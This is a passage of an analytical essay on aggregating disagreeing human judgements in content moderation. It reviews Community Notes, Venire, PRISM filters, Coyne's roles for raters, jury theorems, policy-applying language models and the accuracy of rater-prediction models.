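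*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent peer-reviewed evidence on how quickly notes appear, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. The median time from a post's creation to the display of a note was 18.1 hours, and the mean was 62.9 hours. On average, the posts took 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

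Waiting for agreement probably accounts for less than half of that delay. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 6.2 hours between when a note was written and when it was rated "helpful". Much of the rest passes before anyone writes a note.

Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note, once displayed, cut later reposts by 61.2%, and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* puts the drop at 46.1% for a few months of 2023. But because the notes came late, they reduced total reposts by only 14.9%. Chuai and colleagues calculate that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

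### When the groups don't agree

Community Notes decides whether to show a note on a post. X does not remove a post just because it has a note, although authors often delete their own posts. Chuai and colleagues found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. If contributors can't agree, the post stays up without a note and readers can still make up their own minds.

A platform could apply the same idea to removal by taking a post down only if most of group G and most of everyone else want it gone. Neither post A nor post B meets that test, so both stay up. The platform could instead remove a disputed post unless most people in each group want to keep it.

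| Post | G: would remove | Everyone else: would remove | Removal needs both groups | Keeping needs both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | Keep | Remove |
| B | 20% | 60% | Keep | Remove |
| C | 35% | 35% | Keep | Keep |

The default decides both posts on which the groups disagree. When removal needs both groups, G gets its way on post B but not on post A, which is better for G than majority rule, under which it lost on both. But this rule gives an advantage to people who want to keep a post, because they can block its removal by withholding their agreement, while people who object must persuade the other group. Making removal the default would reverse that advantage and remove the reclaimed slur that most members of G want to keep.

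The calculation behind Community Notes would give a slightly different rule. The midpoint between the two groups is 55% for post A and 40% for post B. A cut-off of 60% keeps both posts, but a cut-off of 50% removes A, just as giving the two groups equal weight did. The rule requires broad agreement only if the platform sets the cut-off high enough.

Refusing to agree can also be a tactic. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. After the note reached "helpful" status, the account behind the claim asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate it as unhelpful. About a day later, the note was back to "needs more ratings". The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least 20 similar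 appeals. Sharp political division may have the same effect without a campaign. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished.

A high bar is easier to defend for notes than for removal. Many notes correct a factual claim, and if people who usually disagree all find the correction helpful, that is some evidence that it is sound. Post A may contain no factual claim the groups could agree on. Readers also lose some context when a post has no note, but members of G may suffer much more if a post that harms them stays up.

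### Venire and the moderator who decides alone

In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue that disagreement among moderators is unavoidable and often useful. They object that one moderator usually decides a case alone, so the outcome depends on who happens to open it. Earlier research they cite found that moderators disagreed about as many as 23% of comments. Having a panel review every case would make decisions more consistent, but volunteer teams don't have the time.

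Venire is therefore designed to identify the cases where a panel would help most. It uses a version of BERT trained on a community's record of past decisions. The program puts a marker for one moderator in front of a comment, predicts how that moderator would rule, and repeats this for the whole team. It suggests a panel if it predicts that neither side would reach 70% of the team, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered.

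The moderator can ignore the suggestion. If she calls a panel, the comment stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see how colleagues voted until they have voted themselves.

The researchers first tested the idea by simulation, treating the raters in the Kumar dataset as moderators. They picked one rater's label at random as the initial decision. For comments sent to a panel, they drew a second label and, if the first two differed, a third. They then checked whether the outcome matched the majority of all five raters.

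The best method prioritized comments where the initial decision was furthest from the predicted view of the other raters. With panels on just over 30% of comments, it was about as consistent as a system with panels on all of them. Choosing comments by predicted disagreement alone did not noticeably improve consistency, even though the system seems meant to find divided cases.

If 55% of moderators would remove a comment, one chosen at random sides with the majority 55% of the time, and a panel of three does so 57% of the time. If 80% would remove it, the figures are 80% and 90%. A panel adds little when the team is almost evenly split, because the extra members are nearly as likely to take the minority's side as the majority's. It helps more when the first moderator disagrees with a clear majority.

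The second test was closer to real moderation. The researchers paid 34 people to apply a rule against rudeness and hostility from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debate. Only one person labelled each of the 3,280 training comments, as is the case for most comments in a moderation log. This time, a panel had to review about 60% of cases to match the consistency of reviewing them all.

Venire was also 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, about the same as the human raters who made that prediction. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the test comments were divisive, so a program that always predicted broad agreement would have done almost as well, with about 61% accuracy.

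Six moderators then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. Five said that the predictions influenced whether they called a panel, most often because a prediction differed from their own judgement. Four sometimes decided against a panel because the prediction matched their judgement.

These trials took place in a sandbox, not a live community. Koshy and colleagues want to know before deployment whether voting would replace useful discussion, and whether predictions get worse because real moderators choose which cases to handle. Delay is also a concern, as one moderator interviewed at the start of the project said a post no longer matters after three days. Another suggested using panels only for appeals.

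### How many votes a panel needs

A panel prevents one person from deciding alone, but one group can still prevail. Venire uses majority votes, and its simulations counted a decision as good if it matched the majority. Suppose a platform draws three panellists at random from its whole population, where 35% would remove post A and 56% would remove post B.

| Votes needed to remove | Chance of removing post A | Chance of removing post B |
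|---|---|---|
| One of three | 73% | 91% |
| Two of three | 28% | 59% |
| All three | 4% | 18% |

A single moderator from the same population would remove post A 35% of the time. When two votes are needed, the panel removes it less often, so post A is more likely to stay up, which most of G opposes. Changing the number of votes needed makes far more difference than replacing one moderator with a panel. If one vote is enough, the panel usually removes post A, but it usually removes post B too.

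In Venire, any member of the moderation team can join a panel. But if the team has no members from G, the panel won't have any either, however accurately the program predicts its disagreements.

### Separate settings for each reader

If each reader could filter posts separately, readers wouldn't need to agree or outvote each other. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* that harm depends on the user and that control should move from the platform to its readers. Kumar and colleagues had already tried one toxicity threshold per person. PRISM gives each reader ten thresholds, covering aspects such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. A lower threshold means the reader tolerates less.

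Several language-model programs, called agents, assess each post. A manager agent reads the post and the reader's profile, then selects up to three expert agents. These analyse the post as a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist would, with instructions about the reader's sensitivities. If they disagree, the manager can call on a "ghost" agent that imitates the reader. Another agent combines the answers and decides whether to hide the post.

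The profile changes as the reader hides posts or leaves them visible. When she hides one, PRISM compares the post's severity score s on each aspect with her current threshold t. If s is lower, the new threshold is

(1 − α) × t + α × s,

where α starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.1 by the time she has rated 100 posts. For a new reader with an insult threshold of 0.6, hiding a post that scores 0.4 for insult lowers the threshold to 0.54.

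The same update applies to all ten aspects, whatever she objected to. If she hides a violent post that scores only 0.1 for insult, her insult threshold drops to 0.45, although she may not mind insults. The threshold rises again only if she leaves up posts that score well above it, but the filter may already be hiding many of those posts.

The researchers built 100 profiles from raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and tested them on 1,702 judgements. The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and neutral posts.

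| Filter | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | 61.8% |
| Personal profile, one agent | 74.5% |
| Personal profile, several agents (PRISM) | 81.5% |

The accuracy improvement of up to 32% reported in the paper's abstract is actually the relative rise in F1, from 61.8 to 81.5. Adding a personal profile produced most of the gain, and the extra agents contributed the last seven points.

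PRISM caught 750 of the 752 posts that readers considered hateful. It also flagged 311 of the 950 they considered neutral, so filtering would have hidden about a third of the posts they were happy to see. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that unwanted exposure usually harms a reader more than overcautious filtering does. That is a judgement about harm, and a reader who disagrees can't change it simply by choosing different thresholds.

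The comparison with older classifiers is weaker. BERTweet, which has no information about individual readers, scored 80.5%, only a point below PRISM. But the researchers took that figure from another paper instead of running BERTweet on the same judgements, so the gap could easily be smaller, larger or reversed. They also claim in their conclusion that gains were equal across age, gender and racial groups, but report no results for those groups. No live users took part, and the raters had supplied at most 25 labels each, a quarter of what PRISM needs before it relies fully on a personal profile.

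### Effects that a personal filter can't stop

A personal filter can hide a post from a reader, but it can't stop other people from acting on the post in ways that harm that reader. Suppose post A spreads a false rumour about G. If the 35% of users who object to it hide it, the other 65% still see it. Some of them may believe the rumour and treat members of G worse, including members who never saw the post. A filter also can't protect the target of a post that publishes a home address or organises a harassment campaign.

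Post B is better suited to a filter. If the main harm comes from reading the slur, people who dislike it can hide the post while members of G keep using the word among themselves. Neither group then has to accept the other's preference, as one would if the post were removed or kept for everyone.

Gajewska and colleagues acknowledge that personal control can also shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the people under attack. They suggest letting users subscribe to profiles maintained by civil society organisations, so that nobody has to read and label abuse to train a filter. This would save members of G some distress, but it would not change what other users read about them.

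PRISM starts new users with the population's median settings, so a reader who changes nothing still gets a default. It also instructs its expert agents to give population norms more weight when a profile is based on few ratings. Members of G therefore begin with a filter that mostly reflects other people's sensitivities.

The researchers would leave severe toxicity to the platform's own policy and use personal settings only for cases that depend heavily on context. Someone must still decide whether post A counts as severe. If it does, the platform removes it for everyone, including the 65% of users who would keep it. If it doesn't, every member of G can hide the post, but none can stop it from spreading.

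## What a rater's judgement is for

Before asking raters whether post A counts as severe, a platform would have to settle what their answers are for. Raters might be applying the platform's own standard, telling it something it didn't know, or deciding the question on behalf of the public. Each of the rival decision rules suits one of these purposes better than the other two.

Coyne calls the three purposes of a rater's judgement extension, evidence and authority. He writes mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones the raters prefer.

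### Extension, evidence and authority

When raters extend the designers' judgement, they give the answers the designers would give if they had time to look at every case. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When choosing raters, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

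Raters who supply evidence give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a post contains a threat, or a community's opinion, such as whether users find a word offensive. Designers can still set the raters' answers aside if they have better evidence.

When raters have authority, the designers have a reason to follow their judgement because of who the raters are, even if the designers think the judgement is mistaken. No single rater has this authority. Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to let it decide. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

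| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Comparison with the designers' own answers | Usually one label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this a threat? | Agreement among raters | Usually one label |
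| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of the above | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Neither of the above | A fair voting rule, which needs a moral argument |

How to treat a rater who persistently disagrees therefore depends on the project. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, she is doing the job badly. If they are answering a survey of opinion, removing her falsifies the result. A platform running such a survey still has to catch careless raters. One method, described by Fleisig and colleagues, is to mix in a few examples on which nobody could reasonably disagree and check only those answers.

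### When majority vote finds the right answer

Majority vote works best when raters supply evidence about a fact. The standard argument for it is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows.

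Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time about whether a post is a threat. All three members of a panel are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. But if outsiders correctly interpret a coded insult only 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 32% of the time, and of a panel of 101, about 2%. Adding more of the same raters makes the majority less accurate, so a platform in that position needs different raters.

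Raters who never speak to each other can also share an error, because they read the same text and lack the same context. Suppose 80% of posts are clear, and each rater has a 90% chance of being right about each one. The other 20% are misleading, and each rater has only a 30% chance of being right about each of those. A large panel would get almost all the clear posts right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy would level off at 80%, only two points above a single rater's average of 78%. A careless reader of the theorem would take that 78% to mean that a large panel is almost always right.

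The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a society's existing moral conventions could provide one, and presumably a platform's written definition of a threat could too. The question "is this toxic?" is less likely to have such an answer. Some raters may take it to mean whether a comment does harm, and others whether most readers would object. A majority vote would then combine answers to two different questions.

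### A predicted share as a survey result

If a platform wants to know what its users think, the 35% for post A is the result it needs, and a majority vote would lose most of that information. A predicted share therefore serves as evidence about opinion, and the platform still has to make the decision. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that popularity alone can't justify such a decision, using the example of a discriminatory policy that most people support.

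If ratings are treated as a survey, the choice of sample matters. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that representing opinion on one example takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, and they mention a study that recruited 641 people but covered only 15 examples. Fleisig and colleagues report that US workers on Mechanical Turk, where the Kumar dataset's raters came from, are disproportionately white and young. Without a correction, a model trained on those raters' answers predicts the opinion of that workforce.

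### Deference when the group is divided

Deference to the target group can rest on either evidence or authority, and the difference shows when its members disagree. Suppose a platform asks 20 members of G whether post A contains a coded insult. Each is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and the platform initially considers both answers equally likely. Opposing answers cancel, and each remaining majority answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A 16 to 4 split therefore gives odds of about 130 to 1 for the majority's answer, while an 11 to 9 split gives only 2.25 to 1. With a split that close, the platform should look further, for instance by asking the raters for their reasons or consulting outsiders who study hate speech.

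If G has authority over posts about G, a vote of 11 to 9 settles the matter as firmly as one of 16 to 4. The platform can't keep consulting better-informed people until it gets a clearer answer, and an outside expert has no vote, however much she knows.

The two roles also call for different members of G. Coyne thinks a wide range of raters matters more than proportional numbers for evidence about harm, because people in different situations notice different harms. The trans participant in the slur study, who saw many supposedly in-group uses of the f-word as coming from outsiders, might know something that would be outvoted in a proportional sample. A group that decides by authority should instead mirror G as a whole.

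Coyne argues that raters have authority because they represent the general population, so giving authority to G alone needs a further argument. He mentions fairness as another possible source of authority, and a defender of deference could argue that fairness entitles people to decide on posts that mainly affect them. But this repeats the argument from stake and has the same difficulties about authors and criticism.

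### Does jury learning give raters authority?

Coyne's classification of jury learning as authority is doubtful by his own conditions, even though a composed jury looks like the natural form for authority.

The quotas in a composed jury can make it unrepresentative, as the moderators' quotas did. Such a jury may still have authority, since Coyne notes a common view that small minorities should have more influence than their numbers would give them. But any authority it has would then come partly from whatever justifies the quota, and jury learning leaves that justification to the practitioner.

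Authority also requires independence from the designers. Coyne considers mixing authority with extension flatly inconsistent. Gordon and colleagues, however, write that practitioners have established ways to "recruit, train, and socialize" people to get the jury they want. Coyne answers a similar worry about developers by saying they can set up a process and then not interfere, as governments do with independent agencies. A platform could do this by fixing the jury's composition before it saw any verdicts and giving up the power to change it. Jury learning allows this but doesn't require it.

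The reasons people give for jury learning point to more than one role for jurors. Gordon and colleagues call jury learning a form of procedural justice, meaning that they defend the process without promising anything about the outcomes. This fits authority. They also want to entrust decisions to "the most relevant, qualified people", which is a reason to treat jurors as evidence. The moderators who chose jurors partly for their expected votes came closer to extension.

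The Kumar raters did not know that a jury system would use their scores. Jury learning is best understood as a tool that can serve any of the three roles, depending on who allocates the jury seats, why they do so, and what question the raters thought they were answering.

### What goes wrong when roles mix

Coyne thinks evidence and authority can sometimes go together. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach correct verdicts and because their members are randomly selected. Coyne names three ways other combinations tend to fail.

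A process defeats itself when one part undermines another. If a platform recruits raters to learn its community's standards but drops those who disagree with its staff, it ends up with a poor measure of the community. The same happens if it seeks out people with varied experiences of abuse and then averages away their differences.

Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave each rater to guess her role. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without clear guidance on whose standard to use. The wording of a question can also change people's answers about the same material. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether something, such as an outfit, had certain features or whether it broke a rule against those features. People were less willing to say that it broke the rule than that it had the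 features. A platform that asks raters only whether the features are present, then treats a "yes" as a violation, may therefore punish more often than its raters would.

Misattribution occurs when an organisation's description of its process doesn't match how the process works. A platform might announce that a representative jury had removed a post, although its staff had chosen the seats and could change them at any time. This would be agency laundering, or what Coyne suggests calling "responsibility laundering", because the raters would seem responsible for a decision they didn't control. An organisation that does leave the judgement to independent experts can fairly say it had good reason not to interfere.

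### How to choose a role

Coyne thinks the use of a rater's judgement depends mainly on what makes an answer correct. If the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, as with the correct dose of a medicine, raters should usually supply evidence about the fact. If the standard is what a community believes, as he thinks it is for offensiveness, they should supply evidence about that community's opinion. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he thinks the choice is between extension and authority.

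Other considerations can decide between extension and authority. Developers have property rights and a reputation at stake in their products, which favours extension for matters such as a chatbot's tone. Extension also keeps developers responsible for harm. Authority suits high-impact decisions that call for democratic input. Coyne would even use it to settle whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts there is a fact about who won, but thinks refusing raises a separate question of democratic legitimacy.

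Coyne therefore advises designers to split a task into separate questions and handle each in the way that suits it. For a post, a platform could ask whether it contains a threat, how many people find it offensive, and whether it should come down. Only the last question leads to an action. Someone must also decide how much the first two answers should count towards the third, and he says this choice could also rest on extension, evidence or authority.

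Post B is hard to place in this scheme because the criterion doesn't show whether G and everyone else form one community or two groups of reasonable people in lasting disagreement. If they are one community, the platform should survey that community's opinion of the slur. If they are two groups, a survey can't settle the question, and the platform has to choose between extension and authority.

### One written policy instead of many opinions

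Many platforms want raters to apply a content policy rather than give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. The guidelines set out one belief, and raters apply it whatever they think. Descriptive annotation invites raters to give their own views, as in a survey. The researchers consider neither approach better in general, but they criticise datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels then neither measure opinion nor follow a consistent rule.

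In Coyne's terms, prescriptive annotation is extension with the designers' judgement written down. Writing it down lets people outside the platform read that judgement and object to it, if the platform publishes the guidelines. It also means that when raters disagree, the platform knows that either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and can correct either problem.

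Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines can increase agreement between raters. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
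| A question about criteria, with a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no useful difference, and raters who received it seem to have fallen back on their own views. Detailed guidelines made a large difference. But high agreement only shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently. If the guidelines told them to label every slur hateful, they would probably agree about post B too, and it would be removed against the wishes of most of G.

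Recent language models can apply a written policy without raters judging each post. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two models that label content under whatever policy the user supplies. *CoPE* (2025) presents a smaller model that lets developers enforce different standards "without relying on predefined value judgments". A platform can then change its rule by editing a document instead of collecting new labels. Labelled examples were still valuable in late 2025, though. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's finding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of them did better on complex tasks.

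Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and tested them on 4,000 of its posts. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. The model caught 67% of the violations and Bluesky caught 12%, but 45% of the posts the model flagged were harmless, while Bluesky's system raised no false alarms. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so these percentages could easily shift in another sample. Two of the researchers decided the correct answers, and a third settled disagreements. The test therefore measures how well a model applies their reading of the policy, which may differ from that of Bluesky's staff.

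### What moves into the drafting

Suppose a platform has a written policy of removing claims that a group is inferior and allowing members of a group to use slurs about themselves. If post A makes such a claim and a member of G wrote post B, the platform removes A and keeps B, along with the crude joke in post C. No threshold on the overall share could produce that result. Nobody has to count objections or compose a jury, and the 65% of users who would have kept post A can at least read the rule under which it was removed.

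The dispute then moves to drafting, where somebody must decide whether to exempt reclaimed slurs. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing which belief to write down can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. Small additions to the text can have large effects. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules on scope and exceptions to a bare list of labels, the models flagged roughly half as many posts. Descriptive ratings could help, since a drafter could apply a proposed rule to old posts and look for conflicts with the predicted judgement of most of G.

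Some disagreement remains even when raters apply the same text. In the Bluesky test, two models with the same 177 rules usually gave the same label. When one called a post rude and the other safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second more often cited the exceptions. The models supplied these citations on request, so the citations may not reveal what produced the labels. They still suggest that the drafter had not made clear when an exception applies.

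Thresholds still have a role as well. The classifier in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that a post violates the policy, and the platform then applies a cut-off. Because the estimate is meant as a probability of breaking a rule, the earlier formula for weighing errors fits it if the estimates are accurate, though someone must still decide how bad each kind of error is.

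A platform could also replace the policy text with past decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a method in which each earlier case that closely resembles a new post counts as a vote for its own label. Majumdar and colleagues found that giving a model examples worked about as well as giving it written rules but was slower. If past decisions replace the policy text, whoever made them keeps influencing new ones.

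Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that handing a policy to a model leaves out much of what moderation involves. Volunteer moderators discuss hard cases and hear appeals, and they learn about their community by applying its rules. If a model takes over, they may lose that knowledge and start rewording the rules to suit the software. The developer's instructions to the model also take priority over the platform's policy. The researchers do not measure how often such losses occur, but their arguments support their view that models should only assist people who remain answerable for the decision.

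No policy defines every word, so human raters use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps. A language model uses what it learned from its training text, which Coyne, discussing a related method, says may reflect moral thinking, community standards or both. If a policy bans posts that "demean" a group without defining the word, the model's verdict on post A may depend on how a vast number of writers have used "demean", though nobody chose those writers to judge the post.

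## Whether models can predict the people they stand for

A platform that relies on predicted raters can follow the people it has chosen only if the predictions are accurate. Juries and deference give extra weight to people who may be rare in the training data. If the model predicts group G's opinions wrongly, a rule designed to give G more influence will instead give weight to opinions G's members don't hold.

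### The jury model's errors

Researchers usually report mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the rating scale. Gordon and colleagues tested the jury model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 new comments from the Kumar dataset.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, one score per comment | 0.90 |
| Jury model that knows only raters' groups | 0.81 |
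| Full jury model | 0.61 |

The ordinary classifier was much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. The jury model was not noticeably less accurate for small groups. Its error was 0.57 for the 424 Hispanic raters in the test, slightly lower than the 0.60 for the 9,087 White raters. This is good evidence, at least for broad racial categories, against the claim that juries must give seats to the people the model predicts worst.

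The errors of 0.62 and 1.05 in the paper's introduction come from a different test. The researchers repeatedly drew jurors to fill the juries that moderators had composed, then compared the predictions with the scores those jurors had given. The ordinary classifier did worse on these more diverse jurors (1.05) than on raters in general (0.90), but the jury model did about equally well on both.

A verdict averages many predictions, so some of the errors cancel. For 550 comments with ten ratings each, the researchers compared the ten raters' average predicted score with their actual average. The jury model was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. The paper describes the 0.41 only as an error on "aggregate test labels", so it may include comments with five ratings, whose averages are harder to predict.

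If the model's errors on the ten raters had been independent, its prediction of their average would have been off by roughly 0.61/√10 = 0.19. The actual error was 0.27, which suggests that the model tends to misjudge several raters of the same comment in the same direction. By the same rough calculation, its prediction for even a very large jury would be off by about 0.20.

The ten raters were also the people who happened to score the comment, so their mix resembled the dataset's. The researchers didn't compare the verdict of a specially composed jury, such as one with half its seats reserved for Black raters, with the verdict of real people in those seats.

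### What group membership leaves out

The full model improved on the ordinary classifier by 0.29 points. Information about raters' groups accounted for 0.09 of that, and information about individual raters for the other 0.20. Treating everyone in a group as having the same view therefore loses more than two-thirds of the improvement.

Suppose half of G would score a comment 0 and the other half would score it 3. A model given only group membership minimizes the squared error used in training by predicting 1.5 for every member. This matches G's average but is off by 1.5 points for each member. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, its predictions also imply that all of G finds the comment toxic, when only half does. The mistake is harmless if the platform needs only an average, but serious if it counts votes or defers only when most of the group agrees.

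The full model can separate the two halves because it was trained on labels from each rater, but a platform has no such labels from most of its users. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the jury model with a newer text component and tested it on five datasets. The rebuilt model was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on the Kumar data.

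One possible reason is that only 40% of raters overlapped between the training and test sets there, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. The model has little information about a rater missing from the training set except her recorded characteristics. Xu and colleagues instead point to differences in what causes disagreement in each dataset. They were comparing the jury model with their own design, so a replication by another team would be useful.

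In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) studied how much demographic details help a model predict the judgements of people it has never seen. They split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, always testing on new raters. Demographic details helped most when the training raters largely agreed and the test raters did not. They suggest that agreement in training gives the model more consistent examples to learn from, while disagreement in testing leaves more differences between raters for demographics to explain.

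Adding demographic details improved predictions only slightly, even in good conditions. In one favourable case, it raised ROC AUC from 0.647 to 0.660. Shuffling the details among raters lowered the score to 0.645, so the real details carried some information. In an unfavourable case, adding them made no difference.

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses raters' demographic details mainly when its prediction from the text alone is uncertain. On a separate dataset of offensive comments, one version raised ROC AUC from 0.716 to 0.757, while the same underlying model reached 0.739 when it used the details for every comment. A platform could reasonably copy this approach, since a rater's race is unlikely to matter for a comment that nearly everyone reads the same way.

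### Predicting the people a post is about

The model that Fleisig and colleagues built for deference had an error of 0.88 with only the text. Adding either demographic details or survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Adding each rater's identification number too raised it to 0.74, even though identity was the jury model's most useful information. The researchers suspect that a language model makes poor use of a number that has no meaning as text.

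Deference depends on the results for raters who belong to the group a comment targets.

| What the model predicted | Text only | With details and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each target-group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The target group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| The same average, only for comments the group found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The last row covers comments that the target group's raters scored at least 1 on average. The model is less accurate on these comments than overall, and they are the ones a platform deferring to that group would be most likely to remove.

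Fleisig and colleagues don't report how many target-group raters these figures are based on. Five people rated most comments, so the "group average" may often be one person's opinion. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool and raters are assigned at random, 80% of the comments rated by anyone from that group have only one rater from it.

The dataset doesn't record whom each comment targeted, so the test also relied on the program's prediction of the target. If the program misclassified a comment about Muslims as one about women, it could still score well by predicting women's ratings accurately. The error of 0.59 therefore leaves out much of the damage from using the wrong group's ratings.

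A lack of data doesn't seem to explain why the model predicted some raters badly. Its error was 0.63 for nonbinary raters, a small group, but 1.24 for liberals, a large one. The error for conservatives was only 0.37. The figures for liberals and conservatives may be unreliable, because even an equal mix of the two groups would give an average error of about 0.8, well above the overall error of 0.69.

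### Dissenters are harder to predict

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms from six families on 46 English datasets and looked for a more general pattern in whose answers the algorithms predicted worst. They gave each rater a disagreement score, which was the average share of other raters who had answered differently on the same texts. They also recorded how much of the dataset each rater had left unrated.

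Raters who disagreed more were harder to predict. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the rating scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 4, that adds 0.4 to the mean squared error. If the typical error is about one point for an ordinary rater, it would be about 1.2 points for a rater who disagreed one standard deviation more.

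People who had supplied fewer ratings were not significantly harder to predict, though the researchers had expected them to be. The estimated effect was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, and even the top of that interval is about an eighth of the effect of disagreement. The result held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out.

Deference changes a decision only when the target group and the majority disagree. A member of G who wants post A removed disagrees with 65% of the population. If she often disagrees with others about posts, she is probably among the people the model predicts less well. Paying her to rate another hundred comments may not improve those predictions much.

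The study can't establish that last point, because it compared different raters and did not add or remove anyone's ratings. It also doesn't show that recruiting more members of G would be useless. None of the algorithms used demographic details, so a model that does might predict some dissenters better, as the jury model did for Black raters. Some people with high disagreement scores were probably careless, and no model could predict careless raters well.

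### Grouping raters by how they vote

If demographic categories reveal little about individuals, a developer can instead group people who tend to give the same answers. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting*, using datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but only 15 had enough different raters to make grouping them worthwhile.

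The method measures how often each pair of raters agreed on texts both had labelled, adjusting for chance agreement. A standard clustering program then sorts the raters into groups, usually three. The developer trains a model to predict each group's label and takes a majority vote of the predictions. Grouping helps when some raters have labelled very little. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of 11 raters supplied 46% of the labels and another supplied 4%, too few to train a good model of that rater alone.

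The simplest version of clustering, with a separate model for each cluster, scored higher than both individual models and a model trained on majority labels on nine of the 15 datasets. On Nigerian Pidgin, its average F1 score was 51.4, compared with 24.0 for individual models. But Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority labels, so the improvement doesn't show that clustering predicts dissenters' labels any better.

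The final vote also gives each cluster equal weight, whatever its size. The Nigerian Pidgin raters formed clusters of three, three and five. If all 11 judged one text, two people in each of the smaller clusters could decide the outcome, so four raters could outvote seven. A developer who adopted clustering only to save computing time might not notice this.

Clusters suit a platform that wants to know what kinds of opinion exist, but they are less useful for deferring to a group. A cluster that objects to post A may include many people outside G who share G's opinion but not necessarily its members' experience or stake.

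### Language models in the raters' place

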